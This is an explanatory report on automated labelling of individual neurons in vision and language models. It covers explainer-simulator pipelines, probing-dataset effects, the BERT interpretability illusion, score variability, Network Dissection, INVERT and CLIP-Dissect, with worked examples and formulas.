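# Automated labelling of individual neurons in vision models and language models

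## Neurons and the limits of labelling them by hand

Automated neuron labelling uses AI models to describe, in ordinary words, what individual neurons, the small computing units of a trained neural network, respond to. It is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks. Most of the work concerns vision models, which take in images, and language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. Both kinds contain thousands to millions of neurons, and for years the only way to find out what a neuron responded to was for a person to study it. Vision research has since moved from pictures that people interpret by eye towards descriptions that a model writes, according to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026). That paper applies the newer methods to living neurons in monkeys.

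### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is −3.018 and its activation is zero. Researchers usually say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive.

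In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for vision models, each neuron applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. In some layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier, the weights linking two neurons form a five-by-five grid. The neuron produces one number at each position in the image, and together these numbers map where it responds. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" only for a single position on it. This report uses "neuron" for the whole channel.

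Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running state, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each token's state separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set out a useful way of seeing what they do. Every neuron *i* has two lists of weights, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for a state x is

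MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ) vₘ

The product x·kᵢ measures how well the current state matches the neuron's key. Applying f, which is ReLU or a similar function, gives the activation f(x·kᵢ). The value vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, which stays fixed once training ends. Whenever the neuron fires, it adds this vector, scaled by the activation, to the running state. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, each layer had 4,096 neurons, and a typical stretch of text activated between 10% and 50% of them.

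In many newer language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through a smooth function similar to ReLU. The key-and-value picture still holds for these models, according to earlier work that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) cites and builds on. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so a neuron may need two descriptions of when it fires, one for each sign.

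The people who build the network can see all of this arithmetic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly", but that it does not know why the mathematics produces the behaviour. The engineers choose the number of layers, the number of neurons and the function f. Training sets the weights by adjusting millions or billions of them a little at a time so that the network does better on its examples. Nobody assigns a neuron a job, so no design document lists what each neuron does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

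It is difficult to work out what a neuron does from its weights, because each weight connects one unlabelled quantity to another. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables, since a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for. This is why researchers want to find out what each neuron's activations track.

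### Reading neurons by eye

In manual inspection, a researcher runs a large collection of images or texts, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the neuron's activation on each. The researcher then looks through the inputs with the highest activation, called the top-activating examples, guesses what they have in common, and tries to check the guess.

Geva and colleagues had graduate students in language processing label neurons by hand. For each of 160 neurons drawn at random from the 65,536 in their model, they retrieved the 25 sentence openings from the training text that activated it most. The students looked for any pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25. One neuron's openings, for instance, were all about the military and ended with "base" or "bases". The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

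Elhage and colleagues reached a much lower figure, with only about 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers passing their test. Their evaluators saw about 20 snippets of text per neuron, with the firings highlighted in shades of red, and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The two results are compatible, since it is much easier to find a pattern in three examples out of 25 than one rule that explains 80% of the strongest firings. One of the three evaluators passed only about 20% of the neurons from ordinary transformers, while the other two passed about 40%, apparently because that person was less willing to ignore weak activations.

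A quick look can mislead in other ways. Elhage and colleagues point out that their evaluators saw few cases where the supposed pattern was present but the neuron did not fire. A neuron that fires on only some mentions of music would have passed as a music neuron. In a note added after publication, they became even more pessimistic because the top examples show only what a neuron does when it fires strongly, which turned out to be a poor guide to its weaker activations.

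Proper checking takes much longer. The standard case is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tested in seven ways:

- They generated images from scratch to maximise each neuron's activation, and got curves.
- They looked at the real photographs that activated it, strongly and moderately.
- They drew artificial curves at many angles, and found that the neuron fired only near its own angle.
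- They rotated the photographs, and watched one neuron fall silent as the neuron for the next angle took over.
- They traced how the weights from earlier layers build a curve detector.
- They looked at which later neurons use the result, and found detectors for circles and spirals.
- They set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

That is strong evidence, but as Elhage and colleagues remark, it took two whole papers to study a handful of neurons. Even then, Olah and colleagues could not fully rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates the neurons. They estimate that their general view of neurons is based on thousands of hours of work.

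GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. It has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons in each, or 307,200 in all. If a person spent two minutes on each neuron, the upper end of what Elhage and colleagues allowed, labelling them all would take 10,240 hours, or about five years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. These labels would be only first guesses, and most would be "no clear theme" if the 35% figure carried over. Checking each guess for one hour, which is very little next to the work on curves, would add 307,200 hours, or more than 150 working years. The largest current models have millions of neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

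Labelling a sample of a few hundred neurons by hand is enough to estimate what share of a model's neurons a person can make sense of. But the sample doesn't help someone who wants to find the neurons that respond to, say, medical dosages, because those are almost certainly not in it.

### The four automated steps

Automated pipelines follow the same logic as manual inspection, but a model does the reading instead of a person. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) set the pattern for text by using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe three roles: the subject model, whose neurons need describing; the explainer, which writes the description; and the simulator, which uses the description to predict the neuron's activations without access to the real ones. Vision pipelines also have a subject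 model, but some pick a label from a fixed list instead of having an explainer write one, and not every pipeline uses a simulator.

Details differ a great deal, but the same four steps recur. An imagined neuron in a language model will show them.

1. **Record activations.** The pipeline runs a probing dataset of web text through the subject model and stores the neuron's activation on every token.
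2. **Select evidence.** It picks out a few passages to show the explainer, usually the ones with the highest activations. Here they are "two *cups* of flour", "a *tablespoon* of oil" and a dozen more like them, with the italics marking where the neuron fired.
3. **Propose a description.** The explainer reads the passages and writes "units of measurement in recipes".
4. **Score it.** The simulator receives this description and some fresh text, and predicts an activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

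Suppose the fresh text contains the six tokens below. (Real scoring uses many more.)

| Token and its source | Real activation | Predicted from "units of measurement in recipes" | Predicted from "units of weight or volume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup (recipe) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| gram (recipe) | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| milligram (medicine leaflet) | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| mile (road sign) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday (diary) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
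| the (news report) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recipe label scores 0.80, while the broader label, which also covers the medicine leaflet, scores 0.99. The explainer could not have detected that the recipe label was too narrow, because every passage it was given came from a recipe. The problem was the choice of evidence, and the score revealed it only because the fresh text happened to include a leaflet. Much of the later work on these pipelines tries to get the second and fourth steps right at an acceptable cost.

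### Neurons without a single theme

A neuron is easier to label when it responds to a single theme that fits in a phrase. A polysemantic neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things, such as the neuron in InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars. A short label for such a neuron will either leave out some of its triggers or turn into a list.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. It holds that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many shared neurons. The network can still tell features apart as long as those that share neurons rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues deliberately use "polysemanticity" for the observation and "superposition" for one proposed explanation of it.

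A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network designed with superposition in mind. Researchers train it to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features and then rebuild the original activations from them, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input. They hope each feature will have one meaning, and they label the features with much the same four steps. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a general shift from labelling neurons to labelling SAE features. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons really lack a single theme, and the debate intensified again in October 2026.

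### When a neuron fires and what it does

Even a label with a perfect score describes only when a neuron fires. It doesn't describe the neuron's effect on the model, which depends on its output vector and how later layers use that vector. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalise the next word, or it might help it count sentences. The label "fires on full stops" fits both, and more text containing full stops wouldn't distinguish them.

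Sometimes knowing which inputs make a neuron fire is almost useless by itself. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in a model's last layer that fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, so that the model can spell out "stragglers" piece by piece. A label based only on when the neuron fires would be accurate but would omit its effect on the next token, which is nearly everything of interest about it.

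The label also describes a correlation measured on a particular set of inputs, not the mechanism that makes the neuron fire. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring description could therefore fail badly on text unlike the text used to score it.

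## Choosing the inputs and recording the neuron's responses

Whoever runs a labelling pipeline determines much of a neuron's label before any model proposes one. They choose the inputs, decide how to turn the neuron's responses into numbers, and pick the examples that the explainer model receives.

### The probing dataset

A pipeline can't find a horse neuron using a dataset with no horses, yet vision researchers have mostly chosen probing datasets because they already had labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters. They took a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and labelled its neurons twice with the same method, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Of the 123 neurons labelled both times, about half received very different labels (60 according to the main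 text, 69 according to the list in the appendix). Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The two datasets differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. Another possibility is that neuron 239 is polysemantic and responds to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each label on the other dataset too. Nearly all the scores fell below the method's threshold, so they concluded that polysemantic neurons were not the main cause. But this check can miss polysemantic neurons. The score measures how much the regions where the neuron fires strongly overlap with the regions that show the concept, so a neuron that fired on every horse would still score badly for "horse" in a dataset with hardly any horses.

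Some researchers advise using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrain only the network's last layer on the probing images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained version matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so even the closer dataset was far from a perfect match.

That advice suits someone studying what a neuron does in ordinary use, but finding unusual behaviour requires unusual inputs. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that most neurons in the language models it studied have one main role. In response, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which documents the finding was based on. The blogger suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and made-up patterns that the model can learn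 only from the prompt.

Size matters too, especially for rare concepts. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score on a probing dataset can stray from the score that unlimited images of the same kind would give. One common score, AUROC, is the chance that an image showing the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. With 95% confidence, its error is no larger than

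√( ln(2/0.05) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where n is the number of images and ρ is the share of them that show the concept. For 10,000 images, this comes to 0.06 if the concept appears in 5% of them and 0.43 if it appears in 0.1%, which is only ten images. AUROC runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is pure chance, so the second guarantee is nearly worthless. These are worst-case limits and actual errors are usually smaller, but halving the limit takes four times as many images. A longer list of candidate concepts also makes it likelier that a wrong one wins by luck.

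Yan and colleagues also propose a simple test of whether a label is stable. The researcher draws images at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, to make a new dataset of the same size, then labels the neuron again. After 100 rounds, the researcher counts how often the neuron received each label. This catches labels that depend on a few images that happened to be in the dataset, but not the pool-table problem, because resampling can't add horse images to a dataset that has none.

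Text datasets have similar gaps. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and found that 15% of the features in a large SAE never fired. The figure fell to 1% with text closer to the training data, and longer passages also lowered it. Neurons fire far more often than SAE features, so a neuron will rarely fail to fire at all. It is more likely that a neuron will fire often enough to be labelled, but that the dataset will lack some of the rarer inputs it responds to.

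### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known warning about datasets came two years before OpenAI's pipeline, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each number, which they call a neuron, they looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences from each source.

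The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering dataset described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels had characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have been confident in a label that didn't fit the other two.

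Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the same neuron often showed different patterns in different sources, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

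Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which differ so much that a simple classifier could identify the source of most sentences from BERT's activations. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction often share a theme, whether or not the direction itself means anything. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. Some common words did become steadily more or less frequent as a given neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, but this held for only 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 23% to 30% within any single dataset.

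The experiment doesn't show how often the illusion affects neurons as this report defines them, because its "neurons" are positions in the model's final running state, not hidden units of an MLP layer. Randomly chosen directions also gave much the same result. The warning about top examples from one source still applies.

One remedy is to use a mixed dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and reports that each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. This suggests that the neurons behave consistently across sources, but the paper studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely than most to do so. Mixing sources can also hide inconsistent behaviour, because the source that produces the strongest activations may supply all of the top ten examples. Taking the top examples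 from each source separately avoids this and takes little extra work, since the activations are already recorded.

### From a map to a number

To rank images, most methods have to reduce a convolutional neuron's map of responses to one number per image. Suppose the map has 49 positions. In a photo with a small dog in the corner, the neuron responds with 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere. In a photo of a lawn, it responds with 5 everywhere. Ranking by the maximum puts the dog photo first, by 49 to 5, but ranking by the mean puts the lawn photo first, by 5 to 1.

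Taking the mean of a neuron's activation map favours textures and scenes that fill the picture, while taking the maximum favours small objects but can let one odd patch decide the ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels vision neurons using CLIP, takes the mean but allows any other summary. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) compares the maximum with the sum, which ranks images of equal size as the mean does. The maximum picks out images with more localised and strongly activating features. A compromise is to take the maximum within each small patch of the map and add up the results.

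Some methods keep the whole map and compare it with regions that people have outlined. Yan and colleagues found in their resampling test that one such method gave more stable labels than *CLIP-Dissect*, and they suggest that the location information is the reason.

In newer language models whose neurons can go strongly negative, researchers must also decide how to handle the sign of the activation. For example, a neuron might reach +6 on cooking verbs and −5 on legal boilerplate. Ranking inputs by activation would show the explainer only the verbs and miss the response to legal boilerplate. Ranking by absolute value would mix the two and make the neuron look polysemantic. It is safer to list and label the positive and negative activations separately, though this can double the number of labels.

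### Which examples the explainer sees

Researchers usually show the explainer only the neuron's top-activating examples. These tend to share an obvious theme, which makes the label specific, but the label may fit only the neuron's strongest responses. The alternative is to show examples from across the activation range, which can make the label too broad. Suppose a neuron's top examples mention cups and tablespoons, and its weaker ones include "a handful of people" and "a long wait". An explainer that tries to cover them all could settle on "words about amounts", which fits every example but is too vague to be much use.

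Paulo and colleagues compared these options on more than 500 SAE features. For each feature, they gave the explainer 40 short passages, which were either the top ones, a random selection of those that activated the feature, or an equal number from each tenth of the activation range. They then tested each label on 100 activating passages from across the range and 100 passages that did not activate the feature. Labels written from top examples were better at ruling out the non-activating passages but missed more of the weakly activating ones, and they scored lower on average. Labels written from a wider range of activations worked better on weakly activating passages, though some were too broad to be informative. A pipeline that uses top examples both to write a label and to score it would never detect that the label is too narrow.

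*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) splits a vision neuron's activations into several ranges and describes each one separately, instead of using one label for the whole range. The resulting description is more complete, but longer and harder to use.

Examples that don't activate the neuron help narrow down what it responds to. If every top image shows a plane against the sky, the explainer can't tell whether the neuron responds to planes in general or only to planes in the sky. A plane in a hangar that doesn't activate the neuron would suggest the latter. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses images that reach at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation as positive examples and images at 20% or below as negative ones. The researchers also tried splitting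 the images at 50%, and counting any activation above zero as positive, before choosing the wider gap. A wide gap makes the contrast clear but excludes images with intermediate activations. Random negative examples are also often too different from the positive ones to be useful. For example, a photo of a kitchen would do little to show whether the neuron responds to planes without sky behind them.

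### How far these choices move the scores

In July 2026 van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such decisions affect the final score. They studied features of SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For roughly 250 features at a time, they changed one thing and held the rest fixed:

- the text corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
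- the examples, with five random draws of ten from each feature's top 100
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases
- the design of the SAE itself, with three types

The table shows how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these five sources. Simulation is the score described earlier. Detection is a test that takes less compute, in which a model predicts which whole passages will activate the feature.

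| Source of variation | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of examples | 50% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Wording of the label | 4% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| SAE design | 2% | 3% | 1% | 15% |

Researchers often use these scores to decide which SAE design is better, but the design accounts for very little of the variation in them. On all five draws, one feature in Pythia received nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score stayed at 0.65, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, a variation that comparing the labels would not have revealed.

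The figures for the draw of examples may be too high, at least for simulation. In Pythia, the average simulation score across all features was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, and the five draws ranked in the same order in Apertus. Chance differences between the examples for individual features should mostly cancel out in an average over 150 or more features, so something common to a whole draw probably shifted the scores too.

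The corpus effect also partly reflects real differences, since a feature may do something different in computer code. This does not explain well the differences between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on the other no more than chance would predict. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that using the SAE's own training data made little difference to their scores. Both findings can be right, because the average score may barely change while individual features change rank.

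The lesson should apply to neurons too, because the sampling and scoring steps work on any list of activations. The percentages may well differ, because a neuron fires on far more text than an SAE feature. Ten passages therefore cover less of what it does, and the passages drawn for a polysemantic neuron could have a different theme each time.

### What to record about a run

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist for anyone who publishes such scores. Their items cover the corpus, the sampling, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. With the other choices in this section added, a careful record would state:

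- the name, size and type of the probing dataset, the length of the passages, and how closely it resembles the subject model's training data
- how the pipeline reduced each activation map to a number, and whether it labelled the two poles separately
- how many examples the explainer saw, which part of the activation range they came from, and how the pipeline chose any non-activating ones
- the name and version of the explainer and of the model that did the scoring
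- which inputs the pipeline used for scoring, and whether the explainer had already seen them
- how many times the researchers repeated the run with fresh examples, and how well the results agreed

For the last item, van der Ben and colleagues suggest two minimum standards. At least half of the variation in scores should come from lasting differences between features rather than from changes between runs, and the top-ranked features of two runs should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. When compared between draws, simulation scores failed both standards in both models.

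## Matching vision neurons to a list of concepts

Once a pipeline has recorded a neuron's activations, the simplest way to label the neuron is to pick the best match from a concept set, a fixed list of words or phrases. This requires a score for how strongly each concept is present in each image. The neuron's label is the concept whose scores follow the activations most closely. At first, people produced these scores by outlining objects in thousands of images. Since 2022 the scores have often come from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image and a text match, and labelling a neuron has become far quicker.

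### Network Dissection

The approach began with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes as perhaps the first method to label vision neurons in words automatically. The method treats each neuron as a crude tool for outlining things in pictures, and labels it with the concept it outlines best.

The outlines to compare against come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers more than a thousand concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most of them, people had marked every pixel that shows the concept, though the scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The method then takes five steps for each neuron:

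1. Run every Broden image through the subject model and keep the neuron's map of responses.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask, M(x), for image x.
4. Compare the mask with the human outline L(x) of each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

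   IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The top line counts the pixels in both regions across the dataset, and the bottom line counts the pixels in at least one.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's masks cover 10,000 pixels, the dogs in the dataset cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 36,000 pixels, so the IoU for "dog" is about 0.11, which is well above the threshold.

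A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because high scores are often impossible. The activation threshold is set so that the masks cover only about 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that fills 5% of the pixels can score at most about 0.10, even if every marked pixel falls on it, and one that fills more than an eighth can't reach the cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off affects how many neurons get a label, but not how networks rank by number of labelled neurons.

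To check the labels, researchers showed people the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They counted only neurons for which an earlier human label had passed this test. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has only 47 textures and 11 colours, too few to cover the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

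Another experiment tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of the same neurons. The mixtures carry exactly the same information, and a network that undoes the mixing in its next step gives the same answers. Yet the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did. In this network, single neurons line up with human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, unlike in the BERT experiment described earlier, where random directions did about as well.

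Network Dissection has two large drawbacks. People have to outline each concept pixel by pixel, and the list of concepts is fixed. If a neuron responds to something that Broden lacks, it gets a poor score or the wrong label, and adding the missing concept means outlining it in a new batch of images. In 2020 Bau and other colleagues published a version that replaces the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that marks objects in images. The probing dataset then needs no human annotation, but the concepts are still limited to those the segmentation model learned from annotated images.

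### Logical formulas and whole-image labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the IoU score but allowed labels to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron in a scene classifier, the best single-concept label from Network Dissection is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, raises the IoU to 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general, not just bullrings.

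There are far too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every concept on the list, keeps the best ten of the longer formulas, and repeats. With 1,105 concepts, each round tests tens of thousands of formulas for each neuron, and each test compares masks across the dataset. This makes the method very slow, and the search can still miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points this out and proposes a search guaranteed to find the best one.

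Across 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one. The formulas alone also don't show whether a neuron has one theme or several. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included at least some unrelated concepts. They counted the seemingly unrelated "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't list as a concept.

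*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which replaces masks with a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the concept. It scores labels by AUROC (described earlier), which compares the neuron's activations on images with and without the concept. INVERT also builds formulas by beam search, but it takes much less computing time because it compares one yes or no per image instead of a whole mask. AUROC also has a standard significance test, which shows whether a label does better than chance would explain. Bykov and colleagues wanted such a test because the IoU scores of published labels are often very small.

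INVERT and Network Dissection were both tested on output neurons, the neurons in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for a known class. In three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the neurons and Network Dissection for about 19%. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because it had to work with rectangles drawn around objects instead of exact outlines, and with output neurons that have no map of responses. On two networks that do produce maps, Network Dissection scored 95% on both, while INVERT scored 99% and 95%.

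AUROC has its own bias towards narrow labels. For one neuron, the best formula of three concepts was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUROC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1% of the images, the best formula was about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the score fell to 0.82. The user has to decide how much precision to give up for a broader label.

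The two scores can also favour very different labels. In one layer of a scene classifier, the single-concept labels with the best AUROC had an average IoU of 0.006, about a tenth of the average for Network Dissection's labels. One layer earlier, Network Dissection's labels had an average AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. So a concept can match the places where a neuron fires most strongly but barely predict which images activate it on average.

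### How CLIP-Dissect works

INVERT still needs somebody to label the images. Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng removed that requirement with *CLIP-Dissect*, which takes the subject model, any collection of images and any list of words. The words can be chosen independently of the images. Their usual list is the 20,000 most common English words.

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training on a huge number of captioned pictures has made the lists for a picture and its caption similar. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well an image and a text match. CLIP-Dissect uses these scores in three steps.

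1. It computes the score of every image with every concept. For N images and M concepts this gives a table P with N rows and M columns, where P(i, j) is the score of image i with concept j.
2. It runs the same images through the subject model and reduces each neuron's response to one number per image, normally the mean of its map. For neuron k, this gives a list qₖ of N activations.
3. It compares qₖ with each column of P, and the concept whose column is most similar becomes the label.

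Here is an example with four images and two concepts, using plain correlation as the measure of similarity.

| Image | Neuron's activation | CLIP score for "stripes" | CLIP score for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Striped shirt | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Red car | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Beach | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with the activations | | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Subtracting each column's mean from its entries gives two centred columns. Their correlation is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. For "stripes" this is 0.1015 / √(0.65 × 0.015875), or about 1.00. For "zebra" it is 0.0835 / √(0.65 × 0.018875), or about 0.75. "Stripes" is therefore the better match, although "zebra" has the higher score on the image that activates the neuron most. "Zebra" correlates less well because the shirt activates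 the neuron strongly but has nothing to do with zebras.

With thousands of images, the measure of similarity matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng compared four:

- Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the means. In the example above it gives 0.89 for "stripes" and 0.86 for "zebra", a much closer result.
- Rank reorder rearranges the activations into the order of the concept's CLIP scores and measures how far the new list is from the original. If the two orders agree, the distance is zero.
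- WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) looks only at the neuron's top images and prefers concepts that fit them better than they fit other neurons' top images.
- SoftWPMI is a version of WPMI without a sharp boundary between top images and the rest.

WPMI starts by converting the CLIP scores for an image x into probabilities p(t|x), which add up to 1 over all the concepts t. If B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, the score is

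WPMI(t) = Σ log p(t|x) − λ log p(t)

where the sum runs over the images in B. The first term is high if the concept suits all of them. In the second, p(t) measures how well the concept suits the top images of the layer's neurons on average, and λ sets how much this counts. It marks down words that would fit almost any neuron.

The weakness of WPMI is that someone has to fix the size of B in advance (28 images in their tests), when the right number probably varies from neuron to neuron. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a probability w(x) of belonging to B. An image that belongs contributes a factor of p(t|x) to the concept's total probability, and an image that doesn't belong contributes a factor of 1. The expected factor is therefore w(x)p(t|x) + 1 − w(x), and the score becomes

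SoftWPMI(t) = Σ log[1 + w(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

where the sum now runs over all the images. In practice, w(x) falls steadily from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest, so only 100 images count. The formula also limits the damage that one odd image can do. In WPMI, an image that CLIP considers a hopeless match for the concept can subtract an almost unlimited amount. In SoftWPMI it can subtract at most about 6.2 if it is the top image and 3.5 if it is the hundredth.

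Cosine similarity gave the right class name for only 15.9% of the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. WPMI reached 87.0%, rank reorder 89.8% and SoftWPMI 95.0%. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron.

### How fast and how accurate it is

CLIP-Dissect is fast because almost all of its computation is shared across neurons. CLIP processes each image and each word once, and the resulting table P is reused for every neuron in every layer. The subject model also processes each image only once, which produces the activations of all its neurons. Labelling another neuron then takes only a little arithmetic on stored numbers. The method requires no training or manual annotation.

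The 2023 published version of *CLIP-Dissect* states that the method can label all neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in 4 minutes, more than 10 times faster than existing methods. Oikarinen and Weng compared its speed with that of three other methods, including MILAN, which writes free-form captions. They timed it on a single Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016.

| Method | Time for five layers of ResNet-50 | Compared with CLIP-Dissect |
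|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 14 times as long |
| Network Dissection | more than 4 hours | more than 60 times |
| Compositional explanations | well over 14 hours | more than 200 times |

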